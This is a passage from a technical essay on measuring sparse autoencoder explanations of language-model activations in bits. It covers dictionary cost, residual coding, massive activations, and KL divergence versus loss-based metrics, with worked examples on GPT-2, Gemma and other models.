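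The charge also makes the size of an ordinary dictionary matter much more. Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary adds only one bit per active feature to the lists, but 154 million bits to the dictionary. On 100,000 tokens that is 1,536 bits per token, more than the lists take in total, so no reduction in L0 could offset this.

In real experiments, either the dictionary or the lists can take more bits. Yeung's SAEs for GPT-2 have 12,288 features, with 32 active on each token. For a cache of 20 million tokens, the same calculation gives under 4 bits per token for the dictionary and about 659 for the lists. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs on 200,000 tokens from Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 4,096 features in 512 dimensions and 64 active at a time. The lists take about 1,216 bits per token at B = 7. The dictionary takes 84 if we spread it over the training tokens, but about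 3,400 if we spread it over the 5,000 tokens set aside for testing. The right figure depends on which activations the receiver is supposed to rebuild, so an account has to state which text it covers.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* also shows that a count without the dictionary can miss a saving. Each direction in its dictionary has nonzero values only in a few fixed coordinates. If each direction used 32 of the 512 coordinates, for example, the values in the dictionary would take about 1 million bits instead of 17 million. Stating which coordinates each direction uses would take another 0.7 million, unless the sender and receiver had agreed on the pattern beforehand. The bound does not reflect this saving, which is substantial for a short text.

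Eight bits per coordinate is a convenient assumption. Fel and colleagues instead use ½ log₂ N bits for each free parameter, a standard choice in MDL, where N is again the number of tokens. The random error in a fitted parameter typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so further digits would only record noise. This formula gives 8 bits at about 66,000 tokens, 10 at a million and 13 at 100 million. The dictionary takes more bits as the text gets longer, but the number of bits per token falls, from 191 at a million tokens to under 3 at 100 million in the GPT-2 example.

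### Whether a shared dictionary is free

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) leaves out the dictionary for a different reason. In its setup, the sender and receiver agree on the SAE in advance, so the SAE's parameters are "shared infrastructure" and only the feature activations count. This has some merit, because researchers do download the same published SAE and use it on thousands of prompts. It would be odd to charge the whole dictionary to each prompt, since that would come to 1.5 million bits per token for a prompt of 100 tokens.

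But a dictionary that two parties agree on beforehand adds no bits to the message only because someone else has already sent it. When we choose between dictionaries, we need to compare those missing bits. An SAE fitted to the activations being sent also breaks the rule that the sender and receiver must agree on the code before they see the data. The convention seems safe for little besides comparing different lists under one fixed dictionary.

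Mencattini and colleagues also measure the length of the lists by L0 alone, which leaves out log₂ D as well. By this measure the one-hot code has length 1, the minimum for any code that uses at least one feature on every token. They recognize that short lists and low error don't guarantee good features, and separately limit how far each feature may mix concepts. That limit addresses interpretability, but it doesn't count the bits needed to describe the dictionary.

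A different approach penalizes each dictionary entry separately. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) trains dictionaries with a penalty on the reconstruction error, another on the coefficients, and a third based on each entry's largest coefficient in the dataset. An entry that is never active adds nothing to the third penalty because its largest coefficient is zero. The paper interprets the three penalties as code lengths, although they have adjustable weights and are not actual counts of bits.

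In bits, the same idea means that a feature should save at least as much elsewhere in the message as its direction takes to state, which for GPT-2 is 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits. If the feature is active on one token in a thousand and the text has a million tokens, it has to save about 6 bits each time. On a text of 10,000 tokens it is active only ten times and has to save 614 bits each time, which is more than most single features can. Many features are at least this rare. In Yeung's GPT-2 SAE, only about 40% of the features were active on more than one token in a thousand.

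### When L0 and description length disagree

An SAE with more features can usually reach the same error with fewer of them active. Someone who minimises L0 will therefore keep enlarging the dictionary until each feature represents one memorised activation. Minimising description length should stop this at some point, because each active feature takes more bits to identify in a larger dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

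They trained SAEs with different widths and L0, all to about the same test error of 0.0150, and rounded the feature activations to roughly 5 bits each. The rounding changed the error by about 0.0001, which is about as much as the error varied between SAEs. Description length was high for the narrowest and widest SAEs and lowest in between. The narrow SAEs used many features per image, mostly small fragments that could belong to almost any digit. The wide ones used few, and those looked like complete digits from the dataset. At the minimum description length, the features looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

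This result is encouraging because most people would choose strokes as the parts of a digit, and the bit count doesn't depend on any definition of a stroke. But the count left out the decoder, which matters because MNIST has only 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. At 8 bits per number, the decoder would add about 105 bits per image for every 1,000 features. By comparison, a list of ten active features out of 1,000 takes about 150 bits. Including the decoder would make the wide SAEs look even worse and could move the minimum towards a narrower one. The experiment doesn't show whether the features there would still be strokes.

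Ayonrinde and colleagues use a smaller example to explain why L0 goes wrong. Enlarging a dictionary often causes feature splitting, in which one feature breaks up into several more specific ones, such as dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. In the example, an activation may contain a direction A, a direction B, both or neither. One SAE has a feature for A and a feature for B. The other has three features that never occur together, one each for A alone, B alone, and both at once. The reconstructions are equally good, but the second SAE always has the lower L0, because when A and B are both present it uses one feature while the first uses two.

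The bit counts are less one-sided. Suppose A and B each occur on 10% of tokens:

| Tokens with both A and B | L0, two features | L0, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Splitting takes slightly more bits per token if A and B are independent, and many fewer if they usually occur together. The two SAEs tie when both directions occur on about 2.5% of tokens, a correlation of roughly 0.16. This seems sensible, since a combination that occurs far more often than chance arguably deserves its own feature.

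The dictionary charge makes the condition stricter. A third direction in GPT-2 would take another 6,144 bits. In the strongly correlated case it saves 0.25 bits per token, so the text must be about 24,000 tokens long before splitting is worthwhile. The sender could use fewer bits by describing the third direction as the sum of the other two, but a standard SAE decoder lists every direction in full.

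Minimizing L0 also discourages hierarchies. All birds are animals, so a sender could first say whether "animal" is active and, only if it is, say whether "bird" is too. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this always takes fewer bits than having separate features for birds and for other animals, even though it has a higher L0. But the difference can be tiny. If 10% of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds, the hierarchy takes 0.569 bits per token and the separate features take 0.573.

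### Searches for a minimum with the dictionary included

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had already counted the bits needed for the dictionary in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023). They wanted to know how many features to look for, and suggested defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations". They wrote the activations as a product of a sparse code and a dictionary, sorted the entries of each matrix into a histogram with 100 bins, and added up −log₂ of the probability of every entry to get what they called the total information. This method is crude because it uses one histogram for a whole matrix, but it counts bits for both the sparse code and the dictionary.

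They tested it on synthetic data with a known number of factors, made by randomly projecting sparse vectors into 32 dimensions. They varied the size of the dictionary and the pressure towards sparsity, and plotted the squared error against the total information. The curves "bounced" when the dictionary had the correct number of factors. Dictionaries of that size gave the lowest error for a given amount of information and best matched the true directions.

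In these plots, Anthropic kept the error on its own axis and never converted it into bits or added it to the total. The plots can therefore rule out a solution that is worse on both axes, but they can't decide between a solution with less information and one with less error. The researchers asked readers to treat the notes as preliminary, like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. They also thought that finding such bounces in real data would be significant evidence that "real features" exist.

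Fel and colleagues have since run a larger search on real activations, from the vision model DINOv3. They group directions into blocks, so the sender names a block and then gives a value for each direction in it. Naming 16 of 8,192 three-direction blocks takes about 164 bits, whereas an SAE would need about 497 bits to name the same 48 directions separately out of 24,576. Larger blocks also leave less error but require more values. Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries of three designs and added up the bits for the names, the values, the dictionary and the error above a fixed limit.

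For their main design, the total was lowest with two to four directions per block. Ordinary SAEs, which in effect have one direction per block, took more bits at every width and sparsity. For another design, the best size was between one and three. When they allowed up to 16 directions per block in a separate measurement, the main design's blocks effectively used about three, which also favors small blocks. This search compared block sizes, while the MNIST one compared wide and narrow dictionaries, so they support different conclusions.

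There is less evidence for language models. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) trains directly for low entropy instead of low L0, and compresses the activations of Llama 3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, into fewer bits. Its features are only on or off, so B is zero and all the bits go to stating which features are on. But a quantity with many possible values, such as a shade of colour, may need several features. The result shows that the activations compress, but not that the total has a minimum at some particular dictionary size.

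Even a clear minimum on a language model might determine little more than the size of the dictionary. Yeung trained pairs of GPT-2 SAEs with the same width, L0 and training text, differing only in the random seed. The bound gives both members of a pair the same length. Yet of the features active on more than one token in a thousand, only 23% had a counterpart in the other SAE whose activations correlated with theirs above 0.9. Training for ten times as long raised this to 42%, so some of the disagreement comes from stopping early.

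## Charging for unexplained variance in activations

The receiver can compute the reconstruction from the dictionary and the feature lists, but she also needs the residual to recover the activation exactly. We have to choose a code for the residual before we can convert a reported FVU, such as the GPT-2 SAE's 0.07, into bits.

### From squared error to bits

Suppose the numbers to be sent follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ², and the sender rounds each one to a multiple of a small step Δ. On average, each number then takes about

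½ log₂(2πe σ²/Δ²) bits.

Numbers that are spread twice as widely take one more bit each. An activation vector contains d numbers, and if they are independent and equally spread, the vector takes d times this length. The residual's numbers have a smaller variance, FVU × σ², so they take fewer bits at the same step. When we subtract one length from the other, the step and the constants cancel:

saving = (d/2) log₂(1/FVU) bits per token.

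Halving the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) always saves half a bit per coordinate, so going from 2% to 1% saves as much as going from 50% to 25%. A sparse autoencoder shortens the total description only if its feature lists take fewer bits per token than its reduction in FVU saves.

Ayonrinde and colleagues did not make this calculation for their GPT-2 example, but their figures are enough to do it. With d = 768 and FVU = 0.07, the saving is 384 × 3.84, or about 1,473 bits. The feature lists take 1,405 bits by the upper bound from the previous section, which leaves a net gain of about 68 bits per token:

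| Part of the message | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| Feature lists | 1,405 |
| Residual | 3,903 |
| Both | 5,308 |
| Raw activations | 5,376 |

Before the dictionary is counted, the SAE's message saves 68 bits per token, or 1.3% of the raw activations. The residual takes nearly three times as many bits as the lists. The dictionary adds 154 million bits, so the SAE's message is longer than the raw activations until the text reaches a little over 2.2 million tokens. But with the residual included, sending GPT-2's weights takes fewer bits than sending either the raw activations or the SAE's message from about 740,000 tokens on. So with this code, the SAE is never the shortest way to convey the activations exactly, however long the text is.

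A gain this small is also sensitive to its inputs. The published 93% could be anything from 92.5% to 93.5%, which alone puts the gain between 30 and 110 bits. The gain disappears if FVU is above 7.9%. But the sender could name the active features as an unordered set, which shortens the lists to about 1,100 bits and raises the gain to about 370. The total savings would then exceed the bits needed to send the dictionary after roughly 400,000 tokens, and the SAE would give the shortest message from there to about 750,000 tokens. That range disappears if the weights are stored in 16 bits instead of 32.

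The formula is more informative about small changes to an SAE. At 21.6 bits per active feature, halving FVU justifies up to 17 more active features per token. One more active feature is worth including if it removes at least 3.8% of the remaining squared error.

These figures assume that the activations vary equally in every direction, that one Gaussian code suits every token, and that the receiver needs the activations at full precision.

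### What the Gaussian threshold means

The average length of a Gaussian code depends only on the variance of the numbers it encodes. The formula therefore holds even if the activations are not Gaussian, as long as the sender uses Gaussian codes for both the activations and the residual. A better code could shorten the encoding of either one.

The threshold also has a meaning in Shannon's rate-distortion theory, which gives the smallest number of bits that any code needs to keep the average error below a chosen limit. For Gaussian activations with equal variances, that number is exactly (d/2) log₂(1/FVU). If GPT-2's activations were distributed this way, no SAE could have a positive gain. A reliable gain would therefore be evidence of structure in the activations that the Gaussian code misses.

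An experiment by Gao and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues describe in their survey, is consistent with this account. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on GPT-2 activations and on Gaussian data with the same number of dimensions. According to their fitted curves, doubling the width reduces the part of the error that depends on width by about 16% for GPT-2 but by only 3% for the Gaussian data.

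The second meaning also allows a fairer comparison between the SAE and the raw activations. If the raw activations are also allowed a 7% error, an ideal Gaussian code encodes them in 1,473 bits per token. The SAE's lists are only 5% shorter than that, whereas in the published comparison they were 3.8 times shorter. An ideal code has to round many numbers jointly. Rounding them one at a time takes up to a quarter of a bit more per coordinate, or about 195 bits in all, so the SAE's advantage over a practical code might be somewhat larger.

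If the receiver doesn't want full precision, the saving may shrink. Fel and colleagues state the squared error δ that they allow and charge about

½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ) bits

for each direction with variance σ². This is close to the ordinary Gaussian charge when σ² is much larger than δ, and close to zero when it is much smaller. They chose this smooth formula because the exact one has a sudden bend where σ² equals δ, which made their results less steady as they varied δ. If we apply it to GPT-2 with δ at 1% of the variance, the saving falls from 1,473 bits to 1,405, and the gain is gone. By the exact formula the saving would stay at 1,473 until δ reached 7%. The choice between two reasonable formulas thus matters as much as the whole 68 bits.

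### A few directions with most of the variance

The assumption of equal variances causes more trouble. Without it, the saving is

½ log₂(det Σₓ / det Σₑ),

where Σₓ and Σₑ are the covariance matrices of the activations and the residual. The determinant of a covariance matrix is the product of the variances along its principal directions, which are perpendicular directions in which the data vary independently of one another, at least as far as correlations go. FVU instead divides one sum of variances by another. A direction with 97% of the variance dominates the sums, but in the products it is one factor among 768.

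Suppose an activation has two directions, with variances 99 and 1. An SAE reconstructs the first with 1% error and misses the second entirely. Its FVU is 1.99/100, or about 2%, and the simple formula gives a saving of 5.7 bits. The actual saving is 3.3 bits, all from the first direction. Uneven variance in the activations makes the simple formula overstate the saving, while uneven variance in the residual makes it understate it, because a residual concentrated in a few directions takes fewer bits to encode than one with the same total variance spread over all of them.

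Real activations can be much more uneven than this. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured activations in the middle layers of ten language models and found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which the activations vary most. This happens because a few coordinates take extremely large values on a few tokens, which the networks use to steer attention. SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, which hides their errors in other directions. If PC1 holds a share w of the variance, the FVU outside PC1 is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported FVU. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, this factor is about 890.

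Delisle and Tan trained their SAEs with 64 active features and four times as many features as the activations have coordinates. Their FVU figures let us calculate the saving both ways, with 7 bits for each feature's value as before:

| Model | FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Saving, simple formula (bits) | Saving outside PC1 (bits) | Feature lists (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 3,003 | 1,086 | 1,189 |
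| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 7,027 | 2,193 | 1,280 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 20,429 | 2,867 | 1,332 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.067 | 0.217 | 7,001 | 3,949 | 1,332 |

Reconstructing PC1 saves only about ten more bits. For GPT-2, the correction turns an apparent gain of 1,800 bits per token into a loss of about 90, although naming the features as a set would turn that loss into a gain of about 200. The larger models keep a clear gain either way. Their activations have more coordinates, so each reduction in FVU saves more bits, while the number of active features stays at 64.

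The corrected savings are probably still too high, because the variance outside PC1 is also spread unevenly across directions. In GPT-2, the next 64 principal components make up 8% of the remaining directions but hold about 46% of the remaining variance. A code that used this would encode the raw activations in at least 186 fewer bits per token. The SAE's saving would shrink by the same amount, unless the variance in its residual is also uneven.

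The 93% for the GPT-2 SAE in the 68-bit calculation probably doesn't have this problem. If PC1 held 97% of the variance there too, an FVU of 7% would be more than twice the variance of all the other directions together. The figure more likely describes normalised activations, or tokens without the extreme values. Delisle and Tan found that for OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the FVU outside PC1 is 10.9 times the total FVU in the original activations, but only 1.03 times in the normalised activations that OpenAI trained them on. A receiver who wants the original activations must undo the normalisation, so the sender has to add each token's mean and length to the message.

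A better code can send the dominant direction, PC1, separately. Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the activations, trained SAEs on the rest, and then added the exact PC1 value back to the reconstruction. This takes one extra number per token. In Qwen, it reduced the FVU outside PC1 from 0.330 to 0.218, which by our formula saves about 1,070 bits. In GPT-2, the FVU fell only from 0.141 to 0.137, which saves 12 bits, barely enough to encode the extra number.

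### Predictable error and what the receiver has

A pattern in the residual might let us send it in fewer bits. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found a strong pattern in SAE errors. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through two of Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using publicly released SAEs. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which SAEs reconstruct more easily, leaving about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these to predict an SAE's error from the original activation, and tested the regressions on the rest.

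The regressions predicted 15% to 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the model, layer and SAE, and 70% to 95% of the variance of its squared norm. Engels and colleagues summarise this as about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm. Shi and colleagues caution that the figure for the vector is an average that weights every coordinate equally, however much error it has. The share of the total squared error that the regressions predict may therefore differ from half.

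None of this shortens the message by itself, because the regression takes the original activation as its input. The receiver doesn't have that activation, and if she did, she would need no correction. If an activation has two independent coordinates, a and b, and an SAE reconstructs a perfectly but always gives zero for b, the error is (0, b). A linear regression on the activation predicts this error perfectly because b is part of the input. But the receiver has only a, which gives no information about b, so the sender still has to transmit all of b.

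The receiver could sometimes use the pattern. If an SAE always returned 90% of the activation, she could divide by 0.9. The SAEs for Gemma do return vectors about 10% too short, but Engels and colleagues found that this explains only part of their result. They think the SAEs are mostly failing to learn large linear subspaces, which is closer to the example with the missing coordinate.

A fairer test for our purposes would predict the error from things the receiver already has. Engels and colleagues tried something similar for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and predicted up to about 10% of the error from the outputs of SAEs on the attention and MLP components just before that layer. That would save about 270 bits per token, but only for a receiver who needs the earlier feature lists anyway. With roughly 60 of 16,000 features active, each list takes over 1,200 bits.

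The result about the error's length is easier to use because the length is a single number, which the sender can transmit in few bits, and the receiver can choose a code to match. In Delisle and Tan's Qwen SAEs, the squared error outside PC1 was about 18 times as large on the 2% of tokens with extreme activations as on the others. With one Gaussian code for all tokens, those few tokens add bits to the code for every residual. Marking which kind each token is takes less than a fifth of a bit on average and saves about 575 bits per token on the residual. A single Gaussian code can therefore greatly overstate the bits needed for the residual, though marking the tokens would also save bits on the raw activations.

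### Larger and narrower SAEs

Engels and colleagues also split the error into the part that their regression predicts and the rest, which they call nonlinear error. In the middle layers, widening the dictionary with the number of active features fixed reduced the predictable part but left the nonlinear part about the same. In other layers, the nonlinear part fell slightly. Using a more powerful encoder to search for better feature values, with the dictionary unchanged, reduced the total FVU by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

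The nonlinear part is also slightly harder to explain. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the predictable part. Its features were also slightly harder to describe in words. This may be because the predictable part consists mainly of features the original SAE has not learned yet, while the nonlinear part contains errors that the SAE itself introduces. Engels and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and support it with tests on synthetic activations, where they knew how much noise of each kind they had added.

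For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, their fitted curve is

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of features)^(−0.317).

Under the same assumptions, the curve lets us estimate whether a wider dictionary saves more bits than it adds. Going from 16,384 features to about a million lowers FVU from 0.31 to 0.22, which saves about 900 bits per token. Each feature takes 6 more bits to identify, so a list of 60 active features grows by 360 bits. That leaves a net saving of 540 bits per token, but the dictionary grows by 30 billion bits, so the larger SAE reduces the total only for texts longer than about 55 million tokens.

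Without the constant 0.186, every doubling of the dictionary would save 568 bits and add only 60 to the lists, so we should always prefer the wider SAE on a long enough text. With the constant, the savings shrink as FVU approaches 0.186, and doubling stops being worthwhile at about 4 million features, even if we don't count the bits for the dictionary. This result depends on extending the curve beyond the widths that Engels and colleagues measured. Nobody has proved that FVU has such a floor, and Shi and colleagues point out that a different method might get below it.

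Training an SAE on a narrower range of text can reduce its error without a wider dictionary. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for the Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. Compared with general-purpose SAEs at the same L0, theirs explained up to 20% more of the variance, and a linear regression could predict less of the remaining error. This fits the idea that the predictable part of the error consists of features the SAE hasn't learned, since a dictionary for medical text has fewer topics to cover.

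When explanations are measured in bits, the medical SAE's advantage applies only if the receiver wants activations on medical text. The dictionary then adds little to the total. For the smaller Gemma model and 16,384 features, it takes about 300 million bits, or 6 bits per token of training text. For activations on many subjects, the sender would have to send either a separate dictionary for each subject or a general one with a larger residual.

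### The exchange rate between error and bits

Many training objectives add the squared error to a penalty on the features, and some papers call the sum a description length. Whether this is justified depends on a number that such papers often leave out or set for convenience. If the sender uses a Gaussian code with noise variance s², a residual e takes

‖e‖² / (2s² ln 2) + (d/2) log₂(2πs²/Δ²) bits.

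One unit of squared error therefore adds 0.72/s² bits. Squared error can't be converted to bits without choosing the noise variance, s². Absolute error has the same problem, since a code suited to it also has a scale that someone has to choose.

The choice of noise variance s² can change which SAE has the shorter message. In an invented example, two SAEs reconstruct activations with 768 coordinates, each of variance 1. SAE A has lists of 1,000 bits and an FVU of 0.10, and SAE B has lists of 1,150 bits and an FVU of 0.07. With s² = 1, B's smaller error saves only 17 bits, which doesn't make up for the extra 150 bits in its lists, so A has the shorter message. With s² = 0.1, it saves 166 bits, so B has the shorter message. If each SAE uses the noise variance that suits its own residual, the formula with the logarithm applies again, and B's smaller error saves 198 bits.

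In *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2025) model each data vector as a combination of dictionary entries plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², so they correctly multiply the squared error by 1/(2σ²). They then set σ to 1 and explain that normalising the data achieves this. But normalising fixes the variance of the data, not the noise. If the noise also had variance 1, it would be as large as the data and the dictionary would explain nothing. If a dictionary leaves 1% of the variance unexplained, the factor should be about 50. Zhao and colleagues use 1, because they also drop the ½.

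They describe the reconstruction error plus the sum of the absolute coefficients as the description length of the data. The description length of the model is only "proportional to" a third penalty, so the total has no definite unit. Their weights seem sensible for training. A search for the best weights on small patches of photographs found 1.33 and 1.01, close to the 1.31 and 1.00 that the theory had recommended. This supports the objective as a way to learn dictionaries, but it doesn't establish how many bits anyone would have to send.

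*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also uses terms from coding theory. It treats the sum of the absolute feature activations as the rate, which normally means the number of bits sent, and squared error as the distortion. Neither quantity counts bits, because both depend on the units we choose. If we measure the same activations in units half as large, the sum doubles and the squared error quadruples, but the receiver needs the same number of bits, provided that we convert the rounding step too.

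Mencattini and colleagues use L0, which doesn't depend on units, as the rate. They look for the lowest L0 at each level of squared error rather than adding the two together. They therefore don't need a conversion factor between L0 and error, but they can't say whether an SAE with more active features and less error is better than one with fewer active features and more error.

The sender can make that choice in bits by fitting the noise variance to the residual and including it in the message. A single variance takes perhaps 16 bits. For GPT-2, a full covariance matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries and takes 4.7 million bits, or about 5 bits per token on a text of a million tokens. Fel and colleagues instead fix the allowed error δ in advance and use the same value for every dictionary they compare. Because they had to choose δ, they repeated the calculation at several values. The best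 block size for their main design hardly changed with δ and became slightly smaller for wider dictionaries.

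## Charging for changes in the model's outputs with KL divergence

The Gaussian charge for unexplained variance depends on the size of an error but not on what later layers do with it. If a receiver wants only the network's predictions, the charge should count only errors that change the outputs. KL divergence does this, and it converts directly into bits.

### The extra bits per token

Suppose the original network writes a text by repeatedly drawing the next token from its output probabilities P. The sender has this text, and the receiver has the replacement model. She runs the replacement on the tokens she has decoded so far and gets probabilities Q for the next one, so the sender can use the code built for Q. A token then takes on average

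H(P) + KL(P‖Q) bits,

where H(P) is the entropy of P. A receiver with the original network would need only H(P) bits, so the KL divergence is the price of using the replacement. H(P) is the same for every replacement, and we can leave it out when we compare them.

The order of P and Q matters. Suppose the original chooses between two tokens with equal probability and the replacement gives one of them only 1 chance in 1,000. Then KL(P‖Q) is about 4 bits, because half the time the sender needs a very long codeword. KL(Q‖P) is only about 1 bit, but it measures the extra bits needed to send the replacement's text to someone who has the original. An explanation is meant to account for the original's text, so KL(P‖Q) is the one to use.

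The receiver in this scheme recovers the tokens that the original chose but not the original's probabilities, which would take a far longer message. GPT-2 computes 50,257 probabilities for each token, which take about 402,000 bits at 8 bits each. It derives them all from a final list of 768 numbers, so a receiver who has its output layer would need only 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits. Even if the replacement came so close that each of these numbers could be corrected with one bit, the corrections would take 768 bits per token, whereas a KL divergence of 0.1 nats adds 0.144 bits per token to the message that conveys only the chosen tokens.

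The charge for activations differs just as much from the charge for outputs. Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* lists GPT-2's prediction loss when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer. For the layer 8 SAE from the earlier calculations, the loss rises from 3.3 to 3.45 nats, or by about 0.22 bits per token. A rise in loss isn't exactly a KL divergence, but it indicates the scale. Correcting the same SAE's error in the activations took 3,903 bits per token with the Gaussian code. (Bloom also gives a more precise figure for the explained variance, 92.57%, which reduces the SAE's 68-bit gain in that calculation to about 35 bits.) We shouldn't add the two charges, since a receiver with the exact activations can compute the exact outputs.

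The length of the explanation also changes when the target is the model's outputs. When the target was a layer's activations, the sender transmitted a list of active features for each token, and the receiver never had to run the encoder. Now the receiver computes the features from the text, so she doesn't need the lists. Each list would also take about 1,405 bits, while the sender can specify any GPT-2 token in 15.6 bits. But the receiver now needs the encoder as well as the decoder, and every part of the original model that the replacement keeps, such as the attention weights.

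### Measuring the divergence

EleutherAI's *generating text using nl to simulate activations* describes a typical procedure. EleutherAI ran Google's Gemma 2 9B on 100 sequences of 64 tokens and recorded its next-token predictions. It then ran the model again with the layer 11 activations replaced by an SAE's reconstructions, and computed the loss of the new predictions and their KL divergence from the original ones. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the same definition, averaging KL(P‖Q) over all positions in the text.

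EleutherAI repeated the measurement with only some of the active features on each token. The researchers recovered much of the loss with fewer than half of the features when they kept the most active ones, but they needed most of the features when they chose at random. The weakly active features on a token therefore seem to contribute little to the predictions.

The measured KL divergence depends on the token positions and the text used. Replacing activations at every position usually does more damage than replacing them at one, because attention carries errors from earlier tokens to later ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave out the first two positions of each passage when they evaluate substitutes. Our formula assumes text that the original network wrote, whereas researchers normally measure KL divergence on passages from the web. At each position the result is still the expected number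 of extra bits needed to encode a token that the original would draw there, but a replacement might do better or worse on text the original wrote than on web text.

The largest difference is between replacing one layer and replacing all of them. With an SAE at a single layer, the receiver needs all of the original model's weights to compute the SAE's input and to continue from its output, so she could run the original without the SAE and have no error. A single-layer figure can rank SAEs at the same place in a network, but it doesn't measure how many bits a complete replacement would need.

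We can't find the KL divergence from replacing every layer by adding up the divergences from replacing each layer alone. For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the network's output scores. Suppose we replace each of 12 layers in turn and find a divergence of 0.001 nats every time. If the 12 changes in the scores are unrelated, replacing all the layers gives about 0.012 nats. If they all point the same way, the combined change is 12 times as large, so the divergence is 144 times as large, or 0.144 nats. The changes could also partly cancel. Errors also compound from layer to layer, so we have to measure the divergence with every substitute in place.

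### How the charge grows with the text

The replacement takes the same number of bits however long the text is, while the KL charge applies to every token. As a rough calculation, take a complete replacement for the smallest GPT-2 with a divergence of 0.1 nats, or 0.144 bits, per token. The original has 124 million weights, which take 992 million bits at 8 bits each. The KL charge alone reaches that figure at

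992 million / 0.144 ≈ 6.9 billion tokens.

On a longer text, sending the original network takes fewer bits than correcting the replacement, even if the replacement itself took no bits at all. On a shorter text, the replacement has to fit into whatever the KL charge leaves:

| Tokens in the text | KL charge (million bits) | Longest replacement worth sending (million bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 0.3 | 992 |
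| 100 million | 14 | 978 |
| 1 billion | 144 | 848 |
| 5 billion | 721 | 271 |
| 7 billion | 1,010 | none |

The limit is proportional to the number of bits per weight and inversely proportional to the divergence. With a divergence of 0.01 nats, it is 69 billion tokens. With the original divergence but weights stored in 32 bits instead of 8, it is about 27 billion. By comparison, when one layer's activations had to be reproduced exactly, the 32-bit weights were the shorter message from about 740,000 tokens. Rounding the weights to 8 bits also changes the original model's predictions slightly, so a strict account would add a KL charge for the rounded network.

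The first row of the table shows the problem with counting bits over a small sample. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, measured KL divergence on about 2 million tokens, which is plenty for a reliable average. But if we also used those tokens as the text to be sent, output errors would hardly count. Halving the divergence from 0.1 to 0.05 nats per token would save about 144,000 bits, which could describe only about 12 extra features if each has an encoder and a decoder direction of 768 eight-bit numbers. On a billion tokens, the savings could describe nearly 6,000. The number of tokens we count should therefore be the number whose predictions the receiver wants, which may be much larger than the test sample.

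### Loss difference

Many papers report how much the loss rises when a reconstruction replaces the activations. This is also a number of nats per token, but it answers a different question. If R stands for the actual frequencies of the next token in the text, then

rise in loss = KL(R‖Q) − KL(R‖P).

If the original network wrote the text, R equals P and the rise in loss equals KL(P‖Q). If people wrote it, the rise measures how much worse the replacement predicts the text than the original does. A replacement can predict that text just as well as the original while making quite different predictions.

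Suppose there are only two possible tokens. At one position the original gives the right token a probability of 0.8, and at the next position 0.2. The replacement gives 0.2 and then 0.8. Each model is confident once and mistaken once, so their losses are identical, at about 1.32 bits per token. But at both positions the KL divergence is

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.8) = 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 bits.

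The replacement has changed the original's favourite token both times, and the loss difference is zero.

The loss can stay the same even without errors cancelling between positions. If the original gives the right token a probability of 0.1, a second token 0.8 and a third 0.1, and the replacement swaps the probabilities of the second and third, the loss at that position doesn't change, but the KL divergence is 2.1 bits.

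A loss difference can also be negative. If a replacement avoids one of the original's mistakes, its loss falls. That would be an improvement in a language model, but it is still an error in an explanation, because it predicts something the network doesn't do. Loss differences are a useful rough guide when a paper gives nothing else, as with Bloom's table, but they can hide changes that KL divergence would count.

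### Loss recovered

A second common measure turns the loss difference into a percentage:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with baseline − original loss).

The baseline is the network's loss when a constant replaces the activations. If the original loss is 3.0 nats, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.35 and the baseline is 10.0, the score is 1 − 0.35/7 = 95%, even though the reconstruction adds 0.35 nats, or about half a bit, per token to the loss. The score is high because the baseline is so poor. Setting the whole residual stream to zero in the middle of a network destroys almost everything the network has computed about the text by that point.

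A baseline with a lower loss gives the same SAE a lower score. If researchers instead replaced the activations with their average and got a loss of 6.0, the score would fall from 95% to 88%. *VASAE* (2026) uses the zero vector as its baseline, while *SharedSAE* uses the average activation and also reports KL divergence. Shi and colleagues warn that scores with different baselines are not comparable. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* avoids this problem by listing both scores for each SAE.

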